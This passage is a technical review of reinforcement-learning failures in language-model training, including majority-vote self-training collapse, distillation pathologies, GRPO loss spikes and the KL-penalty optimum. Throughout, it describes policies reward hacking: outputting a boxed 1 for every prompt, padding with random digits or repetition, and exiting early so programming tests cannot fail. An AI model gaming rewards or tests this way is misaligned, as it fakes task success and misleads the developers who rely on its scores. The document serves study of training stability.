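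Length rewards are a less clear-cut case. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) aimed to shorten Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning. A correct answer earned one point plus up to 0.3 for brevity. In some runs, a wrong answer incurred a small penalty that depended on its length. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500, a set of competition questions, using 5,553 tokens on average.

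| Weight of the penalty on wrong answers | Accuracy at step 200 | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first run) | 86.2% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0 (second run) | 87.8% | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 89.2% | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 88.2% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty degenerated, even when the penalty's weight was one-thirtieth of the brevity bonus's. One of the two runs without a penalty also degenerated, so the penalty is not the only cause of this failure.

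Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's normalisation. When all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, a length penalty makes their otherwise equal rewards differ slightly, and the normalisation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. A penalty weight of 0.01 then has practically the same influence as a weight of 1. But the paper is wrong to describe the advantages as growing without limit, because no standardised advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.9.

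The explanation also depends on longer wrong answers earning less reward, but under the formula printed in the paper they earn slightly more. The runs did degenerate, but the cause is still unknown.

Lee and colleagues call this outcome reward collapse, meaning that accuracy and length fall. The proxy reward may have fallen as well. Putting the benchmark figures for the 0.01 run into the reward formula, without the points for format, gives about 0.97 before training and 0.83 at step 1,200. That would make it similar to the sudden reward collapses in the next section, but slower. The policy could still drift this way under GRPO, because on problems it always solves, rewards differ between responses only because of length.

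### Agreement as a reward

Some developers train without reference answers. They sample several responses to a problem, take the most common final answer as the label, and reward the responses that match it. This works at first because a model's majority answer is right more often than a single sampled response is on average.

The weakness is easy to see with two possible answers and three responses per problem. If the policy gives answer A with probability p, the average push on the log-odds of A is proportional to

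F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 this is +0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. Training therefore strengthens whichever answer is more common, right or wrong, until the responses all agree. A policy that answers "1" to every question has perfect agreement and earns the maximum reward.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) report such a collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems from the *DAPO* dataset, rewarding agreement among 32 responses per problem, and tested it on three other contests. For the first 400–600 steps, accuracy rose about as fast as in a run with real labels, peaking at roughly double the base model's. Then the agreement reward and the divergence from the base model both jumped and test accuracy collapsed, while the run with real labels kept improving. By step 1,200, the self-trained model answered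 every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1.

The formula for F explains why each problem settles on one answer, but not why all of them settle on the same one. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to shared weights, starting from a finding by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, that such training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and consistently led to hacking on 512 or more. In Ding's model there are N problems, and the log-odds zᵢ of answer A on problem i change at the rate

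dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · ⟨F⟩

Here η is the learning rate, λ is how strongly a shared parameter moves the answers to all problems at once, and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over the problems. The first term makes the model more certain of its majority answer to each problem. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem then supplies a smaller share of the training signal. The second term moves the answers to all problems the same way and does not shrink as N grows.

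If half the problems favour A and half favour B, ⟨F⟩ is zero. A chance imbalance will grow, though, as long as most problems are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. More problems means that each one takes longer to decide, which gives the imbalance more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, everything collapsed onto one answer once

λ² · N · ln(F_max / F_start) ≈ 2.6

where F_max is the largest possible value of F, about 0.096, and F_start is its value at the beginning. If every problem starts with a 62% preference for one answer, the limit is about 500 problems at λ = 0.1 and about 125 at λ = 0.2. I.e. doubling the strength of the shared parameter cuts the safe number of problems to a quarter.

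Ding also trained a small transformer by majority vote. Removing the shared direction from it prevented the collapse, and restoring the direction brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions from the transformer's initial state have so far been no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

This is close to the universality result from the multiplication experiment, except that the researchers there fixed in advance how many prompts accepted a wrong answer. Under majority voting, that number grows as the policy adopts the answer, because the vote marks as correct whatever the policy gives most often. Shafayat and colleagues broke this feedback loop by taking the majority labels from the frozen base model. Training was then stable and did about as well as self-training at its best. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gets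 a similar effect with labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy, or from answers to a rephrased version of the question.

Other rewards computed from a model's own outputs have the same problem. He et al. compared several, including rewards for confident token predictions, and found that accuracy rose and then fell under all of them. The timing depended mainly on the starting model. With a confidence reward, the degenerate solution is to repeat a string that the model can predict with near certainty.

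### How strong a counterweight has to be

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study terms meant to keep a policy spread over several answers. In their theory for a single problem, only policies concentrated on one answer are stable when the term is weak, and only spread-out policies are stable when it is strong. At intermediate strengths, both can be stable, and the outcome depends on where the policy starts.

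One such term is a bonus for rare answers. A response receives c · log(G/n) if n of the G responses in its group share its answer. Near collapse, a typical mixed group has G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one different answer. Each copy receives 1 for agreement plus c · log(G/(G − 1)), while the different answer receives c · log G. The rare answer gets the higher reward if c is above 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight. If trainers add the bonus after GRPO has divided the agreement reward by its standard deviation, the threshold for groups of eight rises to 1.55, because the division roughly triples the agreement reward and leaves the bonus unchanged.

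Hwang and Hwang tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without a KL penalty on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most likely answer at the start was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, 66–79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer by step 200. Adding the bonus before the division, with c = 0.6, reduced this to at most 2%, while adding the same bonus after the division left it at 62–77%.

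Accuracy can rise even as a policy collapses onto one answer per problem. Without the bonus, the accuracy of a single response rose from 0.354 to 0.481 as the policy concentrated on majority answers that were often right. With the bonus, it reached only 0.365. But the policy without the bonus lost alternative answers, and the chance that at least one of 32 responses was correct was 0.561, compared with 0.710 with the bonus. At least in the single-problem theory, the bonus also cannot make the policy favour the correct answer when the majority answer is wrong, because a term that treats all answers alike preserves their order.

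By Hwang and Hwang's rough comparison, a KL weight of 0.001, which Shafayat and colleagues used, is far too small to prevent this collapse. At that weight, 100 nats of divergence lowers the reward by only 0.1 points. The Shafayat run is therefore evidence that a very small penalty is inadequate, but it offers little evidence about a substantial one.

### A teacher that favours bad text

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the responses and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token. A token's advantage is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. This rewards text that the teacher would predict, which may be quite different from text that it would write. For example, once a passage has repeated several times, the teacher can easily predict another repetition.

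Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Before training, they ranked the student's responses by the teacher's score. The top tenth were almost never correct and were longer and more repetitive than the rest. After 100 rounds of training, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's responses, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. The loss curve was as smooth as in a successful run with a different teacher and student.

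Accuracy on recent AIME contests nevertheless rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so this is pathological behaviour without a fall in the usual measure of true reward. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports runs that fit the definition of performance collapse better, because the teacher's score rose while accuracy dropped. One student padded its responses until they reached the length limit, and another shortened its responses to a few safe tokens.

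Cui and colleagues reduced the damage without changing the teacher. When they excluded from the loss any response that reached the length limit, the student recovered and averaged 13.2% accuracy over four contests instead of 10.2%. Starting with a student already trained on example solutions avoided the problem and gave an average of 16.4%. Both changes leave the teacher fewer bad responses to reinforce.

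Mismatched stop tokens can cause runaway length, as can a bias toward repetition. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that some student and teacher models end their responses with different special tokens. The teacher then scores the student's stop token as a mistake, and the student gradually learns not to end its responses. Treating the two tokens as the same action restored normal lengths.

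The evidence on KL penalties in distillation is mixed. Cui and colleagues used one, again with a coefficient of 0.001, and the student still collapsed. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) prevented a similar collapse with a constraint towards a reference model, but they also trained on a mixture of responses, so the benefit may not come from the constraint alone. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), a penalty towards the original student nearly eliminated cut-off responses. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports no visible effect from the same coefficient under a different distillation loss.

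### Which measurements exposed the damage

In the clearest of these failures, the scorer gave a high reward to an output that the policy could produce regardless of the prompt: a call to the review tool, a pair of tags, a boxed 1, or a repeated phrase. A measurement reveals the failure if it depends on the part of the task that the policy no longer performs.

Detecting the collapse does not require a separate scorer. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam found it by applying largely the same quality criteria they had used in training to finished decks. For the self-trained model, a few problems with known answers would have been enough. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and Shafayat and colleagues could pick a good stopping point by checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of the training problems.

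Some warning signs can be measured without labels. The jump in KL divergence in the self-training run coincided with the fall in accuracy, so developers may want to record the divergence even when they do not penalise it. Lee and colleagues found an earlier sign in the length runs. The share of groups in which all rewards were equal passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell, but stayed below 0.35 in stable runs.

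A single held-out metric can still fail to reveal the problem. Accuracy rose in Cui and colleagues' collapsed student, and only the rates of truncation and repetition showed that its writing had deteriorated. In Hwang and Hwang's runs without the bonus, the accuracy of single responses improved steadily while correct answers disappeared from the samples.

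## Loss spikes and sudden collapse of the measured reward

Once a policy has settled on an exploit, nearly every response earns a high proxy reward. Some runs then lose even this reward within a few updates. At least five mechanisms can destabilise a run at this stage. Two come from how GRPO turns rewards into advantages, and the others involve a gap in clipping, the optimiser, and the software that generates the responses.

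### What the plotted loss measures

In GRPO, the loss value says little about response quality. At the first update on a new batch, every importance ratio is 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage, which is zero however good the responses are. The optimiser still has a gradient to follow, because making the better responses more probable would lower the loss. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on small-budget runs, warns against reading a near-zero loss as a sign that the policy is not learning.

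A spike must therefore come from something other than quality. The ratios may have moved away from 1, which happens from the second update on a batch onwards. A KL penalty also adds to the loss, and the way trainers estimate it can itself cause spikes. Response length can also change the loss, because trainers that follow *DAPO* average over tokens instead of responses, which gives longer responses more weight. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct, which gives advantages of +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the correct response has 200 tokens and the wrong ones have 600 each, the loss is +0.35. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is −0.58, although accuracy is 25% in both cases.

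With β = 0, one update per batch and equal weight for every response, the loss could stay at zero throughout a collapse.

### When nearly every response scores the same

If an exploit works in 99% of responses, all eight responses in a group get the same reward 92% of the time, which makes their advantages zero. In that case, only the other terms in the loss can change the policy. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the company Prime Intellect, gives a KL penalty and an entropy term as examples.

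Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small run in which this happened. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, and the reward was minus the difference between the response's length and 20. Mukherjee trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with β = 0.001 and groups of eight. Less than 1% of the way through the dataset, the policy was filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. Every response had the same length, so the advantages were zero and the reward stopped changing. The KL divergence had risen sharply by then, but it soon fell to about 0.05 because reducing it was the only way left to improve the objective.

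The reward formula gives −236 for a response of 256 characters and 0 for a perfect one, so the policy was stuck at a poor score. Training may have favoured digits because a digit has fewer characters than a typical word. The policy was still writing nonsense, so the low KL divergence did not mean that it had recovered. Once a response begins with random digits, the reference model probably also assigns a high probability to more digits, so continuing them adds little to the divergence.

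This run shows that equal rewards can stall a language model's learning, but a sudden collapse needs another cause. One possible cause is the few groups whose rewards still differ. *INTELLECT-2* kept sampling until it had a full batch of such groups. In the 99% example, filling a batch of 256 groups would take about 3,300 prompts, and the whole update would come from the 8% of groups whose rewards varied.

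Most of those groups contain one odd response, to which GRPO's normalisation gives a large advantage.

| Rewards in the group | Odd response minus mean | Odd response's advantage | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 1.00s and one 0 | −0.875 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Seven 1.00s and one 0.99 | −0.00875 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

A difference of 0.01 may be only noise in a judge model's scores. Noise pushes the weights in no particular direction on average, but each update is still full-sized, so the weights can wander. Without the division, the second group would push the weights a hundredth as far as the first.

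When a program scores each response as 0 or 1, the difference in reward within a group is real, but the resulting update may still be harmful. If seven responses are successful exploits and the eighth is an honest attempt that failed, the largest penalty in the group goes to one of the last honest attempts.

The arithmetic here is certain, but the claim that it destabilises language models is mostly an inference, because the degenerate length runs in the previous section fit the pattern without having an established cause.

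### Large ratios on penalised tokens

Clipping does not limit the loss from a token that has a negative advantage and has become much more probable. Suppose the advantage is −2.6, the importance ratio is 50, and the upper clipping limit is 1.2. The unclipped term is 50 × −2.6 = −130, and the clipped term is 1.2 × −2.6 = −3.12. The objective takes the smaller of the two, so the token's loss is 130.

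A token can reach a ratio of 50 only if its probability was at most 2% when the policy sampled it, since no probability exceeds 1. For example, its probability might have risen from 1% to 50%. Such a large change is more likely when a trainer makes many updates from one batch or samples from an older copy of the policy. The *INTELLECT-2* run did both, with eight updates per batch and a delay of two steps between sampling and training.

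At a ratio of 50, the token also has fifty times its usual weight in the gradient, but it adds only 0.13 to the loss averaged over a 1,000-token response. A large spike therefore requires many such tokens or much larger ratios.

*INTELLECT-2* traced spikes in the loss and gradient norm to this gap, and found that they led to collapse, particularly in larger models. It added an upper limit, δ, on the ratio when the advantage is negative. With δ = 4, the token in the example has a loss of 10.4 instead of 130 and no longer contributes to the gradient. Training became much more stable. Of the five mechanisms, this one has the strongest support in language models, though the final run also had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

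*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that GRPO is more exposed to the problem than PPO, although both have the same gap. If a correct and an incorrect response start with the same eight tokens, GRPO rewards those tokens in one response and penalises them in the other. PPO estimates an advantage for each token, so a useful token is less likely to receive a large penalty.

Negative advantages can still destabilise training when large ratios are capped. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports a run with a clipping band from 0 to 5 in which the policy improved quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the ratios of many penalised tokens had become very small. Ordinary clipping stops pushing such tokens down once their ratio falls to 0.8, but the wider band let training keep suppressing responses that had been plausible when the policy sampled them.

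*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) compared two lower limits when using *DAPO*'s method to train SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, to answer questions. The tighter limit restrained the penalised tokens but did not make training more stable or reduce entropy.

According to the paper, penalising a rare token usually makes the distribution more concentrated. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, removing the last and sharing out its probability in proportion lowers the entropy from 0.36 to 0.30 nats. Clipping affects rare tokens most because their ratios vary most. A tight lower clipping limit therefore blocks many of the updates that keep entropy down, and in the paper's account the resulting rise in entropy drives the collapse. The two papers are compatible, since the lower limit could be too loose or too tight.

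### How Adam can take oversized steps

Adam sets the size of each weight's step by comparing two running averages:

step = learning rate × m / √v

Here m is the average of recent gradients and v, the second moment, is the average of their squares. With the usual settings, the newest gradient makes up 10% of m but its square only 0.1% of v. If the gradient g is constant, m is g and √v is the size of g, so the size of the step equals the learning rate.

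If the gradients stay close to zero for long enough, v also falls almost to zero. When a gradient g then arrives, m becomes 0.1g and √v becomes about 0.032g, so the step is 3.2 times the learning rate. If the same gradient continues, the step peaks at 6.6 times the learning rate after about 12 updates. The size of g cancels out, so even a small gradient can have this effect. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set norm, helps only if that norm is low compared with the new gradients.

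With these settings, however, v halves only every 693 updates during a quiet period, so most of it remains after a few hundred. A sudden increase in the gradients matters more. If they become ten times larger and keep the same direction, the step peaks at about five times the learning rate, even without a quiet period. A run that discards groups with equal rewards may never have a quiet period.

In reinforcement learning, Adam's objective keeps shifting because the policy's changing behaviour alters its own training data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* notes that this happens even when the environment stays the same. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) starts from the related concern that researchers developed today's deep learning tools, including Adam, for data that does not shift in this way. According to *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Dohare and colleagues showed that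 PPO agents gradually lose the ability to learn, and diagnosed this either as a collapse in performance or as a problem with Adam.

One proposed remedy is to compute Adam's running averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v) over the same period. An update then cannot exceed the learning rate, because the average of a set of numbers is never larger than their root mean square. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) reports a test with a simulated driving agent. Under the usual settings, the agent reached an average score of 800 and became unstable after 600,000 time steps. With equal averaging periods, it passed 700 within 100,000 time steps but also collapsed quickly. Updates larger than the learning rate cannot explain the collapse in the run with equal periods. None of this evidence comes from language models, so Adam's role in their collapses is an inference.

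*Zero Collapse* (2026) explains why a single oversized update can do lasting damage. In its environments, the reward drops abruptly when the policy crosses a threshold. An update that crosses it leaves the policy in a region where almost every sample earns the same low reward, so the samples provide little information about how to recover. The paper's remedy is to limit how far the weights can move in one update. Its experiments did not use language models, but a grading program that gives no reward to answers in the wrong format creates a similar abrupt drop.

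### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Many developers generate responses with a fast sampling program and compute gradients with a separate training program. Even with identical weights, differences in rounding or compression can lead the two programs to assign different probabilities to the same token. If the trainer uses the sampler's probabilities in the importance ratio, the ratio differs from 1 even on fresh responses. It can then trigger clipping or produce an uncapped loss, even with one update per batch.

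Verma compressed the sampler's weights to four bits and found that 18.6% of token ratios were below 0.8 or above 1.2. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, compression changed the first-choice subnetwork in 31% of cases. Verma concludes that the trainer silently clips about one token in five, which is probably an overestimate because clipping also depends on the sign of the advantage. The tokens that are not clipped still contribute to the gradient, but with the wrong weight.

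These figures show that the mismatch exists in language models, but not that it makes training collapse. *INTELLECT-2* reports a collapse with a related numerical cause. The team used `torch.compile`, a PyTorch feature that speeds up a model by generating optimised code. Runs that used it collapsed late in training at every model size, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably without it for 1,200 steps. The team suspected a single faulty piece of generated code, in which case neither the reward nor the policy caused the collapses.

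Slightly old responses did much less harm. When the team trained the same small model on responses from policies up to four steps old, its reward followed the same path as with fresh responses.

### A collapse within five updates

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed a collapse that seems to have started with the exploit itself. They used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and a program that checked the final answer on a tenth of the problems. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, they doubled the step rewards.

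| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Up to 360 | Wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but training was stable |
| 361 | Truncated and highly repetitive responses first appeared among those marked correct |
| 365 | Reward and accuracy fell sharply |
| 365–380 | Length, truncation and repetition kept rising |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding these false positives taught the policy to repeat itself. Each training step had one update, so the policy collapsed about five updates after the first odd measurements.

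An exploit can lower the average reward if it works on some prompts but fails on most. For example, a response that repeats itself up to the 8,192-token limit may never reach an answer. If a few such responses earn a reward by luck, training can make repetition more common on every prompt, even where it earns nothing, because all prompts share the same weights. This would explain how rewarding repetition could make the average reward collapse, though the researchers did not test that step directly.

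Giving detected repetitive responses a reward of zero helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed. This fits the proposed explanation but does not prove it, since repetition could also be a symptom of some other breakdown.

The set-up makes two of the mechanisms above unlikely. With one update per batch, the ratios should have stayed at 1 unless the sampler and trainer computed different probabilities. The researchers usually used the average reward of the other responses to the prompt as the baseline, and they did not divide by the standard deviation. The run collapsed despite a KL penalty with β = 0.001.

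In the same project, performance collapsed when the process reward model was the only scorer. At step 270 the process reward was still rising, but the program-checked reward, which the researchers recorded but did not use in training, fell sharply. The policy had learned to give empty responses or lines such as "Thank you." The reward model's score for each step did not depend on later steps, so these lines scored highly even though no solution followed.

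### An exploit that disappeared and came back

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, including one that let a program pass by exiting before the tests could fail it. In several long runs, the policy learned to hack, its reward fell to nearly zero, and then it learned to hack again, more robustly. The researchers call this "double ascent", and their clearest example is a run with Olmo-32B on APPS, a set of programming problems. They had no explanation and asked readers for one.

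In the main experiments, passing the tests earned four times as much reward as using the required reasoning format. A policy that only stopped hacking would probably still have earned the format reward. If the plotted reward included both parts, its fall to nearly zero suggests that the policy also stopped using the required format, which looks more like a general breakdown than a return to legitimate but unsuccessful attempts.

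The recovery must have begun with the few responses that still earned some reward, because the trainer skipped groups whose rewards were all equal. GRPO-style normalisation gives a single success in a group a large advantage, so a rare hack could have spread again much as it did the first time. By contrast, *Zero Collapse* describes environments where a policy that crosses the threshold has difficulty recovering. The trainer also used responses from a policy one step old, so large probability ratios may have contributed to the collapse, but nobody has tested this.

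A policy may still have its exploit after its hack rate falls. A developer who stopped such a run when the rate was lowest would see almost no hacking, but further training could bring it back.

### A collapse that did not start with the reward

In Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, the reward was simply whether the answer was correct, and the policy over-optimised a different part of the objective. The researchers wanted models that answer questions about images to make more use of the image. For each response, they compared its probability given the full image with its probability given a version that was mostly blacked out. They then added a term to the objective that grew with the difference:

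γ · KL( π(y | question, image) ‖ π(y | question, masked image) )

Unlike a KL penalty, this term rewards divergence, and it has no upper limit. The weight γ sets its strength. With γ = 0.02, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO. With γ = 0.04, training collapsed and average accuracy was 34.4%.

The 7-billion-parameter version already collapsed at γ = 0.02. The training reward fell, and the policy filled its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers. The effect of masking the image varied about 8.4 times as much across tokens as in an ordinary GRPO model. Wang and colleagues infer that the policy learned to increase the added term by producing highly unpredictable text.

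Three of the four methods tested prevented the collapse: a larger KL penalty towards the reference model, a penalty on the policy's entropy, and that entropy penalty combined with a matching one for the masked image. Penalising only the entropy for the masked image delayed the collapse. Average accuracy was 60.4% with the larger KL penalty and 61.7% with both entropy penalties, compared with 58.8% for ordinary GRPO. Without any KL penalty, γ = 0.02 caused a collapse even with both entropy penalties, but γ = 0.01 did not.

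This is good evidence that a KL penalty can prevent at least one kind of reward collapse. However, the same paper shows that removing the penalty (β = 0) does not cause a collapse by itself. In ordinary GRPO, without the added term, removing it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 58.8% to 61.3%. The model did collapse late in training under *DAPO*'s method, which also has no KL penalty but differs from GRPO in several other ways. An entropy penalty delayed that collapse and raised accuracy from 55.0% to 62.3%.

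A stronger KL penalty was less useful in the *INTELLECT-2* experiments. It delayed the collapse but slowed learning, and the team judged it ineffective. The penalty may have worked better in Wang and colleagues' runs because it directly opposed the term that was driving the policy away from normal text.

### Warning signs before the reward falls

According to Verma, most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward collapses. No one has followed all the main signs through a single collapse, so the order in the table combines several runs. The thresholds are practitioners' rules of thumb, and those for clipping and length come from *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025).

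| Usual order | Sign | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread of rewards within groups | Standard deviation falling towards zero |
| 2 | Entropy falls | Below 0.10 for about ten steps (Verma) |
| 3 | Gradient norm | A steady rise, even without spikes (*INTELLECT-2*) |
| 4 | Clip fraction, the share of tokens that clipping affects | A steady rise, or more than 30% (von Csefalvay) |
| 5 | Entropy rises again | An upward turn after the initial fall (*INTELLECT-2*) |
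| 6 | Response length | Mean length changed by over 30%, or over 20% of responses truncated (von Csefalvay) |

Either a fall or a rise in entropy can signal trouble. Verma describes a fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05, as happens when a policy narrows to one kind of response. In a choice between two tokens, this would mean that the likelier token's probability rose from about 86% to about 99%. In the *INTELLECT-2* experiments, entropy first fell, then began rising after about 150 steps, and every test run collapsed soon after the rise. Entropy also rose as Wang and colleagues' policy broke down into unrelated text. An alarm set only for low entropy would miss both cases.

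A rising gradient norm is also ambiguous, because it can occur when a policy is hacking a judge. In the *INTELLECT-2* experiments, smaller models stayed stable while the norms of both 32-billion-parameter models climbed. QwQ-32B broke down earlier than a similar model derived from the same base, and the team suspected that its previous round of reinforcement learning had made it less stable. Clipping the gradient norm at 0.05–0.1, far below the common limit of 1.0, delayed the instability without much effect on learning.

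The 30% limit on the clip fraction does not apply across algorithms. The method in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which clips whole responses instead of individual tokens, clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still trained more efficiently. *DCPO* (2025) reports occasional abnormal spikes in the clip fraction under both GRPO and *DAPO*, so a single high reading may not indicate a problem. Comparing the clip fraction with its earlier values in the same run is safer than comparing it with a fixed limit.

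Changes in response length can give an early warning or a very late one. Von Csefalvay finds that gradual changes often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures. But in Cheng and colleagues' run, length, truncation and repetition among the responses marked correct changed only about four steps before the collapse. That is too late for someone who checks the charts once an hour, so an automatic stop would be more useful. They saved a copy of the model every 50 steps, so the last one before the collapse would have been from step 350. Restarting from it with the same rewards could easily lead to the same collapse.

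## The policy that a KL penalty aims for

The KL penalty prevented some of the collapses described so far but not others, partly because it changes which policy is best on the training objective rather than acting against exploits specifically. A short formula gives that best policy exactly.

### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

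where the sums run over all possible responses y. Suppose a trainer could set the probability of every response freely. Adding a little probability to response y changes the objective at the rate

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β

If this rate were higher for response A than for response B, moving probability from B to A would raise the objective. At the optimum, the rate must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

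π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows exactly how far any other policy falls short:

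J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the optimum is unique. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability and that the reward has an upper limit, which keeps Z finite. The formula uses rewards on their original scale, so it does not apply directly to GRPO's normalised rewards.

### What the formula means

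The formula reweights the reference model by multiplying each response's probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one response earns one point more than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and 72 billion at β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Responses with equal rewards get the same factor, so the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among them. Li and colleagues call this a filter, and it holds at every β above zero.

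*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. A smaller β treats each reward point as stronger evidence. At β = 0.04, a one-point difference in reward counts as evidence of 72 billion to one in favour of the higher-scoring response, far more than any reward model warrants.

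In the Bayesian view, fine-tuning may fail because a flawed reward makes the posterior a bad target, or because training doesn't reach the posterior. Better optimisation helps only with the second problem and makes the first worse. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without it, if one response scores higher than all others, the best policy gives that response every time. They acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β.

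The formula can also be read as a price on moving probability. For any two responses a and b,

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

If response a starts out k times less likely than response b, the two become equally likely when a's reward is higher by β · log k. At β = 0.1, a response that is a thousand times less likely needs an extra 0.69 points of reward. One that is a million times less likely needs only 1.38, because the required difference grows with the logarithm of k.

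### When the penalty stops an exploit

Suppose the reference model uses an exploit in 0.09% of its responses, and a program gives each answer one point if it accepts it and zero otherwise. The model also finds an honest solution 20% of the time on an easy prompt, but almost never on a hard one. The table shows the optimal policy for each prompt.

| β | Honest solution, easy prompt | Exploit, easy prompt | Exploit, hard prompt |
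|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 40.4% | 0.18% | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 97.0% | 0.44% | 11.8% |
| 0.14 | 99.2% | 0.45% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.45% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.45% | nearly 100% |

On the easy prompt, the exploit makes up 0.09/20.09, or 0.45%, of accepted answers at every β. On the hard prompt, the exploit has probability one half when exp(1/β) equals 0.9991/0.0009, or β ≈ 0.14.

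The penalty keeps the exploit from taking over on the easy prompt because honest solutions already earn the full reward, so switching to the exploit would increase the divergence and gain nothing. On the hard prompt, the alternative to exploiting is failing. Switching entirely to the exploit there increases the divergence to log(1/0.0009), or 7.0 nats. At β = 0.02, that is a penalty of 0.14 points, while the reward rises by almost a whole point. At β = 0.04, the exploit would remain in the minority only if the reference model used it less than about once in 72 billion responses.

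Many prompts lie between these extremes. If the reference model finds an honest solution 0.01% of the time, the exploit makes up 90% of the accepted answers at the optimum. The protection also depends on the exploit and the honest solution earning exactly the same reward. If a judge model gives the exploit 0.1 points more than an honest solution, then at β = 0.02 the exploit makes up 40% of the rewarded answers even on the easy prompt.

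A single β therefore has very different effects across a training set. Dymetman calculates that a target pass rate of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. He suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating β from it. This would make the setting easier to interpret, but exploits also count as passes.

### Why a tiny penalty differs from none

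As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with its rejected answers filtered out. Dymetman proves that this filtered policy has the smallest divergence from the reference model of all policies whose answers always pass. On the easy prompt, the filtered policy would still exploit 0.45% of the time.

At β = 0, there is no unique optimum. A policy that always exploits, one that always solves the problem honestly, and any mixture of the two all earn the maximum reward, so the result depends on the path that training takes. In the earlier softmax example, four updates without a penalty left the exploit with a probability of 84% and the honest solution with 0.8%. Filtering the starting policy would have given 71% and 29%.

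*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a mathematical model of training with an error-prone verifier. Without a penalty, wrong answers either disappear or take over completely, depending on how well the verifier distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. With any positive β, the share of wrong answers settles at a single stable level in between. The model uses forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, so the result may not apply to the usual penalty.

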